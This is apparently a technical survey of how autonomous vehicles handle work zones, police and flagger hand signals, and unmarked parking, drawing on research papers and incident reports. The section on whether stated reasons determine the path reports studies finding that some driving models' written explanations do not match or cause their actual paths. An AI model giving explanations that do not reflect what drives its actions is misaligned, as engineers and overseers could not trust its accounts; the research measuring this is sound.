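In WZPlanner, the network that Sahu and colleagues trained to find work-zone edges also predicts lane lines and up to two possible driving paths. It uses a camera image and, optionally, lidar. A navigation command (left, right or straight on) rules out paths that lead the wrong way, and the car follows the remaining path with the highest confidence. An early version predicted paths the same way as edges, but a separate path component that uses the whole scene was much more accurate.

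The researchers trained the latest version on 125,626 simulated images from two virtual towns. On other images from those towns, its ADE was 0.08 metres. In four towns not used in training, the error rose to about 0.61 metres, with or without lidar. That is most of the 0.87 metres a centred car has to spare on each side, though some of this error may be harmless.

Its edge detection got much worse in the new towns, where the F1 score for work-zone edges fell from about 0.72 to 0.17. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real edges found. The system normally centres the car between the painted lines and stops doing so only within 25 metres of a detected work zone, so if it misses the work zone, it may keep following lines that lead into the works.

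A separate lidar-based speed limiter gives some protection. If the nearest obstacle ahead is *d* metres away, it limits the speed to

*v* = √(2*a*(*d* − 3)), with *a* = 2 m/s²

The limiter caps the car's speed at about 8.2 m/s when an obstacle is 20 metres away, 5.3 m/s at 10 metres and zero at 3 metres. But it considers only objects within 1.4 metres of the car's centreline, so it would not slow a car passing through the middle of a 3.86-metre gap between cones, where no cone is that close. The car could still brake for a digger or a worker behind the cones.

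WZPlanner completed only about a third of its simulated drives without fault. SimLingo, a much larger driving model built on a VLM, completed slightly more without fault even though Sahu and colleagues had not trained it on their work zones, but it had more collisions. WZPlanner's overall driving score was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.20). Its clearest advantage was speed, at about 10 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card compared with 727 for SimLingo.

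The researchers also trained the network on three real recordings and tested it on a fourth, made at night. The network scored 0.99 for paths but only 0.51 to 0.55 for work-zone edges. The paths in these recordings were probably easy to predict, since the network reproduced them without locating the edges well.

Recordings of human driving can show how people respond to a closure. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026) recorded 33 people in a driving simulator. They collected 1,183 passes through work zones, or about 3.7 hours of driving, in conditions that included rain, darkness, a bend and a missing warning sign. In one layout, a person in virtual reality played a worker and placed cones as the driver approached.

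The model uses the previous two seconds of the car's motion, the driver's steering, pedal use and gaze, nearby vehicles and workers, and the layout of the lanes and roadworks. It predicts six possible paths for the next five seconds. The best of the six had an average displacement error of 1.09 metres, compared with 1.18 metres for the best published alternative. This measure counts only the path that turned out to be most accurate, but a car has to choose one in advance. The test also used only three drivers. Tests on two other groups of three gave errors of 1.35 and 1.50 metres, so the error varied more between groups of drivers than between the two models.

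Removing the steering and pedal signals raised the error by 17%, while removing information about the work zone and workers raised it by about 8%. Removing gaze made almost no difference. A driver who has started to turn the wheel has already chosen where to go, so the model gets part of the answer from the driver. Zhang and colleagues note that in a driverless car, those signals would come from the car's controller. A model that relies on them might continue whatever the car was already doing.

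Some of the largest prediction errors occurred when drivers hit a pole, collided with the roadworks, stopped unexpectedly, braked for a cone that had entered the road, or drove onto the kerb. Copying human drivers has a limit, because a prediction with zero error would have reproduced the collisions.

### Vision-language models as planners

*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six planners based on vision-language models (VLMs) on the ROADWork dataset. The planners failed in 70% to 82% of scenes, with GPT-4o doing best, even though VLMs learn from far more varied images than most driving models, which might be expected to help them with unusual layouts. The study counted a plan as a failure if its average displacement error was over 50 pixels and its final displacement error was over 100, and a scene as a failure if more than half of its plans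 failed.

To find out where the planners failed, the researchers described each failed image as a graph of objects and their relations, such as "in front of" or "to the left of". They grouped similar graphs with software and sorted the groups by hand into eight patterns:

- dense cones or barrels on the pavement
- a dead end
- large work vehicles in the way
- borrowing another lane to get past the works
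- a lane that shifts sideways
- overreaction to signs
- speeding up at the exit from the works
- a turn through the works

Dead ends and turns produced the largest errors.

To correct planning failures, REACT-Drive uses code written in advance. For each past failure, a VLM receives the image, the failed path and the correct one. It fills in a short list of rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane. It then writes code that marks part of the road as closed and chooses a destination. If that destination is too far from the drivable road or from where the human driver went, the VLM tries again. In a new scene, REACT-Drive looks for a similar past failure and runs its saved code, and a smoothing algorithm draws the path. If there is no close match, a VLM plans the path from scratch.

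REACT-Drive's ADE was 54.7 pixels, compared with 201 for a VLM without the rules and 208 for one that the researchers fine-tuned on ROADWork. They describe the improvement over ordinary VLMs as roughly threefold. But their tables are inconsistent about which model produced the 54.7. One lists that score under Qwen2.5, while another lists it under GPT-4o and shows 86.5 for Qwen2.5. If the second table is right, the reduction for Qwen2.5 is closer to twofold.

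Lane borrowing also poses a problem that the average doesn't show. REACT-Drive had its lowest ADE on this pattern, 21.6 pixels, but also its highest collision rate, 17%. The VLM without the rules had no collisions there, despite an ADE of 211 pixels. Liao and colleagues explain that a correct route sometimes has to pass close to work-zone objects. ROADWork also lacks accurate depth, so some of these collisions may be overlaps in the image rather than real contact. Even so, a low ADE does not establish that a path is safe.

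REACT-Drive took 0.58 seconds per scene, compared with 17.9 seconds for the fine-tuned VLM, because it usually runs saved code instead of generating a new answer. A car at 8.3 m/s travels about 5 metres in 0.58 seconds and about 149 metres in 17.9 seconds.

The paper also reports experiments with a real vehicle in 15 work zones, but REACT-Drive did not control the vehicle. The researchers collected 100 images from these sites, and two team members drew the correct paths by hand. REACT-Drive's ADE on these images was 64 pixels, about half that of GPT-4o, the next best. This is useful evidence that the saved remedies work in other places, but it does not show that a car could follow the resulting paths.

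Retrieval works less well for a new kind of failure. REACT-Drive's final displacement error (FDE) on turns through work zones was 275 pixels when the researchers excluded such turns from the saved cases, compared with 127 when they included them.

Jiang and colleagues tried to improve the VLM itself. Their WorkDrive model takes three images and five recent positions of the car. It produces a written explanation, a manoeuvre label such as "steer left", and 15 positions covering the next six seconds. They trained it on 14,331 examples from ROADWork. To create the explanations for training, separate vision models listed the cones, barriers and other objects in each scene. A language model then classified the driver's decision, named its causes and combined them into one explanation. Another step discarded low-scoring explanations.

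The researchers hid future images from the language model while it named the causes, so that it could not work backwards from what the driver did. But its list of objects marked those near the driver's future path, which still gave it some information about what the driver did.

In a final stage, they rewarded the model when its manoeuvre label matched the curve of its path. The table shows the results after each addition, with errors in pixels.

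| Training | ADE | FDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 42.34 | 14.7% |
| With written reason | 11.87 | 41.47 | 12.3% |
| With reason and manoeuvre label | 11.01 | 38.35 | 11.5% |
| With reward for matching label and path | 10.68 | 35.87 | 7.0% |

GPT-5.2, the best general-purpose VLM in this test, had an ADE of 16.09 pixels without any training on work zones. These scores are not comparable with REACT-Drive's, even though both projects used ROADWork, because the tests clearly differ in difficulty. General-purpose VLMs had errors of 16 to 19 pixels in Jiang and colleagues' test but averaged well over 100 in Liao and colleagues'.

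Jiang and colleagues credit the reasoning with a 9% reduction in average displacement error (ADE), but that figure includes the effect of the manoeuvre label. The written reason alone reduced ADE by only 1.9%, and with explanations from a weaker language model and no object list it gave no reduction. It did lower the collision rate. The researchers did not test the label without the reason, so their results don't show whether the label needs the explanation. The final reward doesn't check the explanation, so a model could name the wrong cones and still receive the full reward if its label matched its path.

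### Whether the stated reason determines the path

A model's written reason for its path could help engineers investigate an error, but only if the path depends on that reason. The model might instead compute the path directly from the images and generate a plausible explanation separately.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by training driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. This suggests that the models gained little from training on written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the reasoning it writes.

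Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that directly. They edited the written reasons of four models that produce both text and a path, then had each model plan again from the edited text. They subtracted the change in the path that rewording alone caused, then compared the remaining change with the effect of blanking the cameras.

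For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did. Changing the reason's meaning moved the path only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras. The path seems to depend on some text being present, but only slightly on its content.

Alpamayo-1.5, a newer model from Nvidia, responded more to changes in meaning, which had 14% to 19% as much effect as blanking the cameras. This comparison may understate the influence of meaning, because blanking the cameras removes nearly all the information the model has. When the researchers reversed Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision, the end of its path moved by about 2.1 metres on average, which could be more than half a lane.

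Alpamayo-1.5's unedited reasons were still a poor guide to its direction. When a reason described a move left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. In one of the researchers' examples of a mismatch, the stated plan was to nudge right to clear work-zone barricades on the left. The test may be too strict for small nudges, because a car that moves round a barricade and back can end up on either side of its original line, as can a car on a bend. AutoVLA hardly responded to changes in its reasons, yet its path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. A reason can therefore match the path without causing it, since both can follow from the same image. The same caution applies to WorkDrive's matching labels.

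The researchers also erased objects from the images if they were given as reasons in the models' explanations. The new explanations no longer included them, so the explanations did depend on the images. However, the paths did not always follow the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its path stayed almost the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. It found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on these questions and its path error (*r* = −0.1). With 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a substantial relationship remains possible. The paper also reports giving Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, which did not change its path. This seems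 to conflict with Manalu and colleagues' result, but it comes from only one scene, so their larger test deserves more weight.

Together, these studies give engineers good reason to distrust an explanation such as "moving left because of the cones" until they have tested it. They could delete or shift the cones in the image and check whether the planned path changes as the explanation implies.

### Experience on public roads

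There is little public evidence on how autonomous vehicles handle real work zones. *User Experience of Navigating Work Zones with Automated Vehicles* (2025) analysed 38 YouTube videos from 2018 to 2024, 30 of Teslas with a supervising driver and 8 of Waymo vehicles. It identified 117 strengths and 105 problems. These counts can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people choose which drives to post and the study excluded videos without narration or captions.

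Decision-making and planning had 38 strengths and 15 problems. The strengths included successful detours and cases where a car followed the vehicle ahead through a confusing layout. Problems outnumbered strengths, 25 to 14, in following and navigating temporary road layouts. Following another vehicle is a sensible way to resolve an unclear layout, but if that vehicle is a construction lorry, it could lead the car into the works.

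Reactions were positive in 77% of the Tesla videos and 38% of the Waymo videos, or 68% overall, although the paper also gives the total as 74%. Only three Waymo videos had positive reactions. Tesla's drivers, unlike Waymo's passengers, could also take over before a mistake became serious, so the comparison shows little about which system plans better.

Aurora reported 3,500 miles of driving through construction in Texas over nine months, with about 40 sites a week on the route between Dallas and El Paso. It said its lorries regularly passed work zones safely but did not say how many times they failed or a human driver took over. The statement also dates from 2022, so it is better evidence of how the company approached lane closures than of how well its lorries handle them now.

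In the videos, interaction with people had the worst balance of strengths and problems, with 7 strengths and 21 problems. In a 2023 video, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a construction site and stopped near the edge of an open trench. A worker put cones in front of it, and it eventually reversed away. In a 2024 video, workers waved at a stuck Waymo vehicle and moved cones to clear a path, but it did not move.

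## Following police officers, flaggers and other people directing traffic

When cones and road markings leave the layout unclear, a person can direct vehicles with hand signals, as long as the ADS interprets them correctly. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might not stay stopped after stopping for an officer's hand signal, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the regulator's notice.

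To act on a gesture, an ADS has to answer five questions:

1. Is this person directing traffic?
2. Does the person have the authority to do so?
3. What does the gesture mean?
4. Is it meant for this vehicle?
5. Does it still apply?

If an ADS answered each of the five questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 77% of the time.

An autonomous vehicle must first work out whether a person is directing traffic, which can be hard because people near a road also wave to friends, hail taxis and stretch. Someone who stands in the carriageway, faces the traffic and repeats a gesture is probably directing it. A uniform is weaker evidence than it seems, because an officer may be at a junction only to keep watch.

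### Who has authority

An officer's direction overrides a traffic signal. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, gives officers' directions the highest priority of any instruction on the road. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. Germany's traffic code also puts officers' signals above all other rules, but drivers keep their duty of care. An ADS can therefore follow an officer's wave through a red light, but it must still check for collisions and wait if a cyclist is still crossing.

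Flaggers at road works should be the easiest people to interpret, because they usually hold a paddle with STOP on one face and SLOW on the other. Under FHWA's national manual, a flagger stops traffic by holding the STOP face towards it and raising the other palm. The flagger then releases traffic by turning the paddle to SLOW, and may wave drivers on with the free hand. Flaggers normally have authority over traffic passing the works, but local law determines whether they can wave a car through a working red light.

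Crossing guards have a narrower job. They wait for a gap in the traffic, then step into the road with a STOP paddle so that people can cross. When the guard leaves the road, the ordinary rules apply again, but the guard often doesn't gesture for drivers to proceed. An ADS that waited for a gesture could block the road.

Cities can also appoint other people to direct traffic. California drivers must obey these people if they are wearing the city's official insignia, which may vary from city to city. A parking attendant can direct cars on the landowner's behalf, but only on the landowner's property.

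Bystanders usually have no authority to direct traffic, but the car can use their gestures as information. A resident's wave past a fallen tree is evidence that the way is clear, and a raised palm may be a warning about a cable on the ground. The car should not treat a bystander's wave as permission to run a red light.

Directions from a person controlling traffic can also conflict with the vehicle's operating limits. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a road that leads to a freeway, where it isn't allowed to drive. The officer probably doesn't know about the restriction. The car has to disobey the officer or leave its operational design domain, unless it can stop somewhere harmless and get help.

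### Turning images into gestures

A common method starts with body-pose estimation. A neural network locates a person's joints in each camera frame, including the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. Software then rescales the positions so that they don't depend on where the person stands in the image or how far away they are. One way to do this is

*p′ⱼ* = (*pⱼ* − *c*) / *s*

where *pⱼ* is the position of joint *j* in the image, *c* is the midpoint of the hips and *s* is the length of the torso. A raised hand then produces nearly the same numbers at 15 metres as at 30. With 17 joints, two coordinates each and 30 frames a second, one second of video becomes 1,020 numbers.

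A second network classifies the sequence. It needs several frames because a raised hand with the palm forward could be an order to stop or the start of a beckoning motion. Recurrent networks update a memory with each frame, while temporal convolutional networks detect short patterns of movement. Graph networks also use the connections between joints.

Reducing a person to a skeleton removes differences in clothing, skin colour and background, which should help the classifier work on people who weren't in its training data. It also removes the uniform, the paddle and the illuminated wand, which are the best evidence of authority. An ADS therefore needs to keep the original image and assess the person's equipment and position separately. A person in a reflective vest could be an officer, a builder or a cyclist, but one standing in the middle of a junction beside a patrol car with its lights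 on is very likely to be directing traffic.

Distance makes all of this harder. In an image from the 60-degree camera in the road-sign example, a person 1.75 metres tall is about 58 pixels tall at 50 metres. The forearm is about 8 pixels long and the palm about 3 pixels wide, so the image shows very little about which way the palm faces.

Gestures aimed straight at the car are also hard to read. An arm pointing at the camera looks short in a flat image, so a pose network has less information when the gesture is most relevant. Lidar or a second camera can recover some of the missing depth.

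### Gesture datasets

Researchers have few recordings for training and testing these systems. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes TPGR, a set of 21 videos in which people imitate eight standard Chinese police gestures. Some show them indoors or on a pavement, where officers do not usually direct traffic. The survey calls TPGR the only public dataset of its kind, but *Gesture Matters* (2026) also lists TCG, which records traffic police gestures as three-dimensional body poses.

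*Gesture Matters* is about pedestrians. It proposes a standard set of four gesture classes and uses the skeleton-based method described above with the WIVW dataset, for which Brand and Schmitz collected gestures in real traffic. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) adds two small datasets, Acted Traffic Gestures (ATG) and Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild (ITGI). The researchers filmed ITGI from a car during a bike race, while police directed traffic around the town. Some junctions had one idle officer and a few cones, while police vehicles blocked others and several officers guided cars past.

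| Dataset | Contents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TPGR | 21 videos of eight Chinese police gestures | People imitating officers, sometimes indoors |
| TCG | Traffic police gestures as 3D body poses | No image of uniform or surroundings in the pose data |
| GLADAS | Simulated pedestrians, seen from the front | No real people |
| WIVW | Pedestrians' gestures in real traffic | Few lessons about official signals |
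| ATG | Informal traffic directions | One actor and a fixed camera |
| ITGI | Police directing traffic, filmed from a car | No labels |

ITGI is the only one of the six datasets that shows real officers at work from a driver's position, but it can't be used to score a model until someone labels it.

Small datasets also make it hard to tell whether a classifier works on new people. If TPGR's 21 videos each showed a different person, and a model trained on other data interpreted all 21 correctly, the model could still fail on up to 13% of people, at the 95% confidence level. If the same person appeared in both the training and test videos, a high score would be even weaker evidence that the model works on new people.

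New countries add further difficulty because their gestures differ. China's eight gestures include separate signals for changing lane and pulling over. In Germany, an officer's outstretched arms tell traffic in front and behind to stop and release the traffic to either side, so much of the meaning depends on which way the officer is facing. Many American officers improvise, so a classifier trained on the Chinese set could learn all eight gestures perfectly and still have no class for a Californian officer's flick of the wrist.

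TPGR's labels start some time after each gesture begins, which gives a model more frames to work with but can train it to respond late. A car moving at 8.3 m/s travels just over 8 metres during a one-second delay.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models might avoid some of these problems, because they can use the uniform, the cones and the gesture together and don't need a fixed list of gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* tested several that had no special training. The models described gestures such as "stop" and "reverse" in words, and the researchers checked whether the gestures could be classified correctly from those descriptions.

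The models' captions had F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for captions by human experts. Either the experts' captions left out much of what the gestures meant or the classifier that read the captions made mistakes, and the same problem may explain some of the models' low scores. The labelled clips also show only one actor. VLMs have improved a lot since early 2025, so these scores probably don't reflect how well the best current models would do.

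*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) suggests that timing deserves attention. It tested models on first-person traffic videos. Several did better than chance without special training, but none did well. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse. Labelling each frame with its time is a simple way to help models follow a sequence. Extra frames seemed to improve the results of smaller models but worsen those of larger ones. Predicting whether someone will cross differs from interpreting a traffic director's order, but both depend on small movements over a second or two.

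The number of frames matters particularly for a wave. If an officer's hand goes back and forth twice a second and the model receives two frames a second, the hand can be in the same position in every frame and look like a still palm, which usually means stop. The model needs more than four frames a second to capture that motion, but more frames take longer to process. The compressed model that Pal tested already took about 11 seconds to answer.

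### Whether the gesture is for this car and still applies

An officer often directs one lane at a time. To an officer 20 metres away, cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are about 10 degrees apart, and at 40 metres about 5 degrees. An autonomous vehicle that misjudges where the officer is facing by a few degrees can therefore attribute a wave to the wrong lane.

Eye contact helps human drivers, but an iris is only about 12 millimetres across, which is less than one pixel at 30 metres with the camera described earlier. A car therefore has to rely on the head, torso and arm. The head can be misleading because officers look around while they hold traffic with a steady arm. Other drivers' reactions also provide evidence. If the car ahead in the same lane sets off after a wave, the wave was probably for that lane.

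In the collision behind the November recall, a Waymo vehicle briefly lost sight of an officer, which raised the last of the five questions, whether an order still applies. Waymo hasn't published how the software chose its action. One plausible explanation is that it relied too heavily on what the sensors could currently detect, and followed the traffic light or the ordinary rules of the junction once the officer was out of view.

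Germany's traffic code deals with this directly. An officer's signal remains in force for as long as the officer keeps the same stance, even after lowering the arms. An ADS needs a similar memory, and a simple model shows how long it should last. Suppose an officer changes which traffic may move every 30 seconds on average, at random times. The chance that an order has changed after *t* seconds out of view is

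1 − *e*^(−*t*/30)

The chance that an officer's order is outdated is about 10% after 3 seconds out of sight and 28% after 10. An order to stop therefore probably still applies when a lorry has hidden the officer for a few seconds, and obeying it for too long usually only causes delay. An order to go becomes outdated at the same rate, but acting on an outdated one can put the car in front of crossing traffic. The ADS should therefore keep following "stop" until it detects a new signal, but discard "go" soon after it loses sight of the officer.

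The car also has to distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left. If a lorry blocks the view, the car should keep waiting. If the cameras have had a clear view of the spot for several seconds and nobody has been there, the officer has probably left and the traffic light applies again. Without this distinction, a car that remembers the officer could keep waiting through several green lights after the officer has left.

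### Moving wrongly and waiting wrongly

The remaining uncertainty has to become a decision. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light when an officer waves. All the numbers here are invented. The ADS estimates a 90% chance that the gesture means "go" and, if it does, a 70% chance that it is addressed to this car. The chance that the car has permission to move is

*P* = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Let moving without permission cost 50 units on average. Most such mistakes would end in sharp braking and a few in a collision. Waiting another five seconds without need costs 1 unit. The expected costs are then

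- moving: (1 − 0.63) × 50 = 18.5
- waiting: 0.63 × 1 = 0.63

The car should wait, even though it probably has permission. Moving becomes the cheaper choice only when

(1 − *P*) × 50 < *P* × 1, or *P* > 50/51 ≈ 98%

More evidence can raise the probability above the threshold. A probability of 0.63 is the same as odds of 1.7 to 1. The officer now turns towards the car and repeats the wave, which the ADS estimates is 20 times as likely if the car has permission to go as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 34 to 1, or 97%, just short of the threshold. Then the car ahead in the same lane drives off, which is five times as likely if the officer has given that lane permission to go. The odds rise to 170 to 1, or 99.4%, which is above the threshold, so the robotaxi should go.

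Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the officer's intention is fixed, but they often aren't. If the driver ahead misread the same wave, that car's movement should count for much less than it does in the calculation.

The threshold also depends on who is waiting. If a fire engine is stuck behind the robotaxi, a five-second delay might count as 10 units instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 83%. An ADS with one fixed threshold would proceed too readily at some junctions or wait too long at others.

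By the same arithmetic, a car should act on a doubtful "stop" more readily than on a doubtful "go". At a green light, a stationary car should stay put if there is more than about a 2% chance that somebody has told it to stop. A car moving at 30 mph needs a different rule, because braking hard for someone waving to a friend can cause a rear-end collision. It can slow down gently while it gathers more evidence.

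Human drivers can also creep forward to see whether the officer objects. If the driver is wrong, this does less harm than driving off, and the officer's reaction helps the driver decide what to do next. But officers may take it as defiance. A Waymo vehicle edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

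### Performance on public roads

In February 2019, Waymo published a video of one of its cars obeying a police officer at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had lost power. It was an early demonstration that an ADS could follow hand signals in real traffic. It was also one successful drive that the company chose to publish, and with the lights dark, the car didn't have to put the officer above a red signal. (Dark signals later caused a different problem in San Francisco, where a power cut in December 2025 left Waymo vehicles waiting for remote confirmation.)

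In 2024, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed Waymo's programme for police, fire and ambulance crews. Police1, a news site for police officers, reports that TÜV SÜD compared the programme with AVSC-I-01-2024, a set of industry guidelines for how automated vehicles and their operators should deal with emergencies. The review included closed-course tests. According to a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), these covered the ability "to recognize instructions from officers and to handle active accident scenes".

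A closed-course test can show that a vehicle follows at least some instructions, but not how often it fails to. Even if a car obeyed all 100 staged signals, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Closed-course tests also tend to leave out obstructions, such as a passing lorry that hides the officer.

Much of the programme teaches people what to do around the vehicle. Waymo's specialists had trained more than 15,000 emergency workers from over 75 agencies by the end of 2024, according to Waymo (2024). An online course from Waymo and GHSA, the association of state highway-safety offices, covers how to free passengers and disconnect the battery. Such training is useful after a crash, but it can't reach every officer who might direct a robotaxi, so the car still has to follow directions from officers who have never taken the course.

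A case in Los Angeles in November 2025 shows how much a human driver infers without any gesture from police. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports that a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the scene of a high-risk arrest at about 3:40 a.m., after police had chased a stolen vehicle. The suspect was lying face down in the street. Officers shouted at the car to move away, and it slowed and signalled a right turn, according to *Driverless Cab Drives Past Police Standoff While Suspect Is On The Ground* (2025).

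Waymo's spokesperson said that the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles, then turned into an open area where other vehicles were also travelling. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that it ignored a roadblock, but most human drivers would probably have gone another way on seeing a man on the ground surrounded by police. The police said the car didn't affect their operation, according to InsideEVs' *‘The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car’*.

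In 2026, an empty Waymo blocked the road as emergency crews arrived at a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it away. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, describes the officer's body-camera video. An instruction to clear the road is harder for an autonomous car to follow than an instruction to stop, because the car has to find somewhere else to go, perhaps by reversing or mounting a kerb.

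By July, NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and demanded that their makers solve it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). San Francisco's fire department had raised similar complaints in 2023, but NHTSA addressed its demand to the whole industry and treated the incidents as more than local mishaps.

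Waymo responded most clearly on hand signals with its November recall, which it said would "strengthen" how its vehicles handle junctions with manual traffic control. Claims Journal reports that the defect affected software from before an update on 17 September, and that Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. If the September update contained the full fix, some vehicles drove with the defect for up to seven weeks after the fix was ready.

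The update covers commands from people at junctions, but police also direct traffic with vehicles, tape and flares. The incident on Interstate 280 happened on the day Waymo completed the update. Two weeks later, a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither incident involved an officer's hand signal at a junction, so they don't show that the update failed, but they do suggest that it fixed only one form of a broader problem.

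Like passengers' videos of work zones, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A fair estimate would require the total number of times robotaxis encountered a traffic director, including the times nothing went wrong.

### Checking that an officer is genuine

Anyone can buy a reflective vest, so a prankster or a thief could try to direct a robotaxi. The car can look for a patrol vehicle, official markings and other drivers obeying the same person, but these signs don't prove that the person has authority. Stronger checks would use a channel that is hard to fake, such as a digitally signed message from an officer's radio or a call from the car's operator to the police dispatcher. Under California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, emergency officials can send a company a message marking off an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. That works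 for a fire that lasts an hour, but it is too slow when an officer needs one car to stop immediately.

Most human drivers would also obey a confident stranger in a reflective vest at a junction without verifying their authority. They may be better than autonomous vehicles at noticing suspicious details, such as trainers worn with a police uniform or an officer who seems to be directing only expensive cars. Because the vehicles in a fleet run similar software, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

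The consequences in the earlier example suggest a sensible compromise. A car can obey almost anyone who tells it to stop, since a false order usually wastes only time, but require much better evidence before it follows a wave through a red light. This makes robotaxis easy to obstruct. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping can also be unsafe for passengers, who may have good reason to want the car to keep moving when a stranger steps into the road and holds up a hand.

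## Stopping and parking where no space is marked

At most stops, nobody at the roadside directs a robotaxi. It has to find a place near the address the passenger gave that is free, legal, acceptable to other people and useful to the passenger. A gap beside a fire hydrant may be free and close to the door but illegal. A legal space across a six-lane road is little use to someone with a pushchair, and a legal stop in a narrow lane may block a refuse lorry.

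On private land, a vehicle may also need permission to stop. The passenger's driveway may be the best place, but the vehicle often can't tell whose driveway it is. A shop's car park may be open to customers but not to a robotaxi waiting for its next ride. In a grass field at a fair, an attendant may decide where each car goes, and a car that picks a roomier spot disrupts the row.

### Painted bays and free space

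Automated parking systems mostly either detect painted bays or measure free space. To find a bay, software commonly combines images from cameras around the car into a view from above, then searches for lines and corners. *Holistic Parking Slot Detection with Polygon-Shaped Representations* (2023) describes older line-finding methods as very sensitive to light and to the quality of the markings. Newer systems use neural networks instead. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a bay by its function as well as its markings, including its type, its entrance and often whether it is occupied.

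Free-space methods can detect parking spaces without painted markings. In *Crowdsourcing On-street Parking Space Detection* (2016), Liao, Roman and colleagues mounted an ultrasonic sensor on the passenger side of a car to measure the distance to the nearest roadside obstacle. As the car drives along a street, short distances indicate parked vehicles and longer ones indicate gaps. The length of a gap is the car's speed multiplied by the time the longer readings last. At 5 m/s, 1.5 seconds of longer readings means a gap of about 7.5 metres.

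This method needs a vehicle on each side of the gap, and its accuracy depends on how those vehicles are parked, according to *Parking Spot Classification based on surround view camera system* (2023). An empty gravel lot has no parked vehicles to use as a reference. To choose a valid space in an empty lot, a system must detect the markings, according to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021), but a gravel lot has none. *Parking Occupancy Detection and Slot Delineation* (2021) describes unmarked parking areas as a particular problem in low- and middle-income countries such as India. A human driver who arrives first would probably park at right angles to a fence, clear of the entrance, with room for others to form a row. A developer can give a planner the same preferences, but the vehicle can't use its sensors to confirm that the lot's owner shares them.

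### Tesla's Smart Summon

Even at walking pace, a car can misjudge which space is physically free. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone app to call a car across a car park. It's a driver-assistance feature, not an ADS, so the user has to watch the car and can stop it by releasing a button.

In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million Teslas after reports that cars using Actually Smart Summon had hit posts and parked vehicles (NHTSA, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions*, 2025). The agency closed it on 3 April 2026, having counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries (NHTSA, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts*, 2026). The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring vehicles and short bollards, typically early in a session, when the user couldn't see all round the car in the app.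 In two crashes, the software hadn't detected that snow was covering the front cameras.

Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. Four dealt with blocked cameras and two with detecting gates and other objects. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were minor and occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, there was at most one known crash per 20,000 sessions. Owners probably don't report every minor collision, though, and some users must have stopped the car in time, so the rate for an unsupervised car would be higher. NHTSA also states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

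### Learning from cars already parked

A row of parked cars can indicate where to park when there are no painted lines. Suppose the centres of five cars along a fence are at 0, 2.6, 5.3, 10.5 and 13.1 metres. The usual spacing is about 2.6 metres, so the 5.2-metre interval between the third and fourth cars suggests room for another car at about 7.9 metres, facing the same way as the rest. However, drivers may have left that place empty because there is a gate in the fence.

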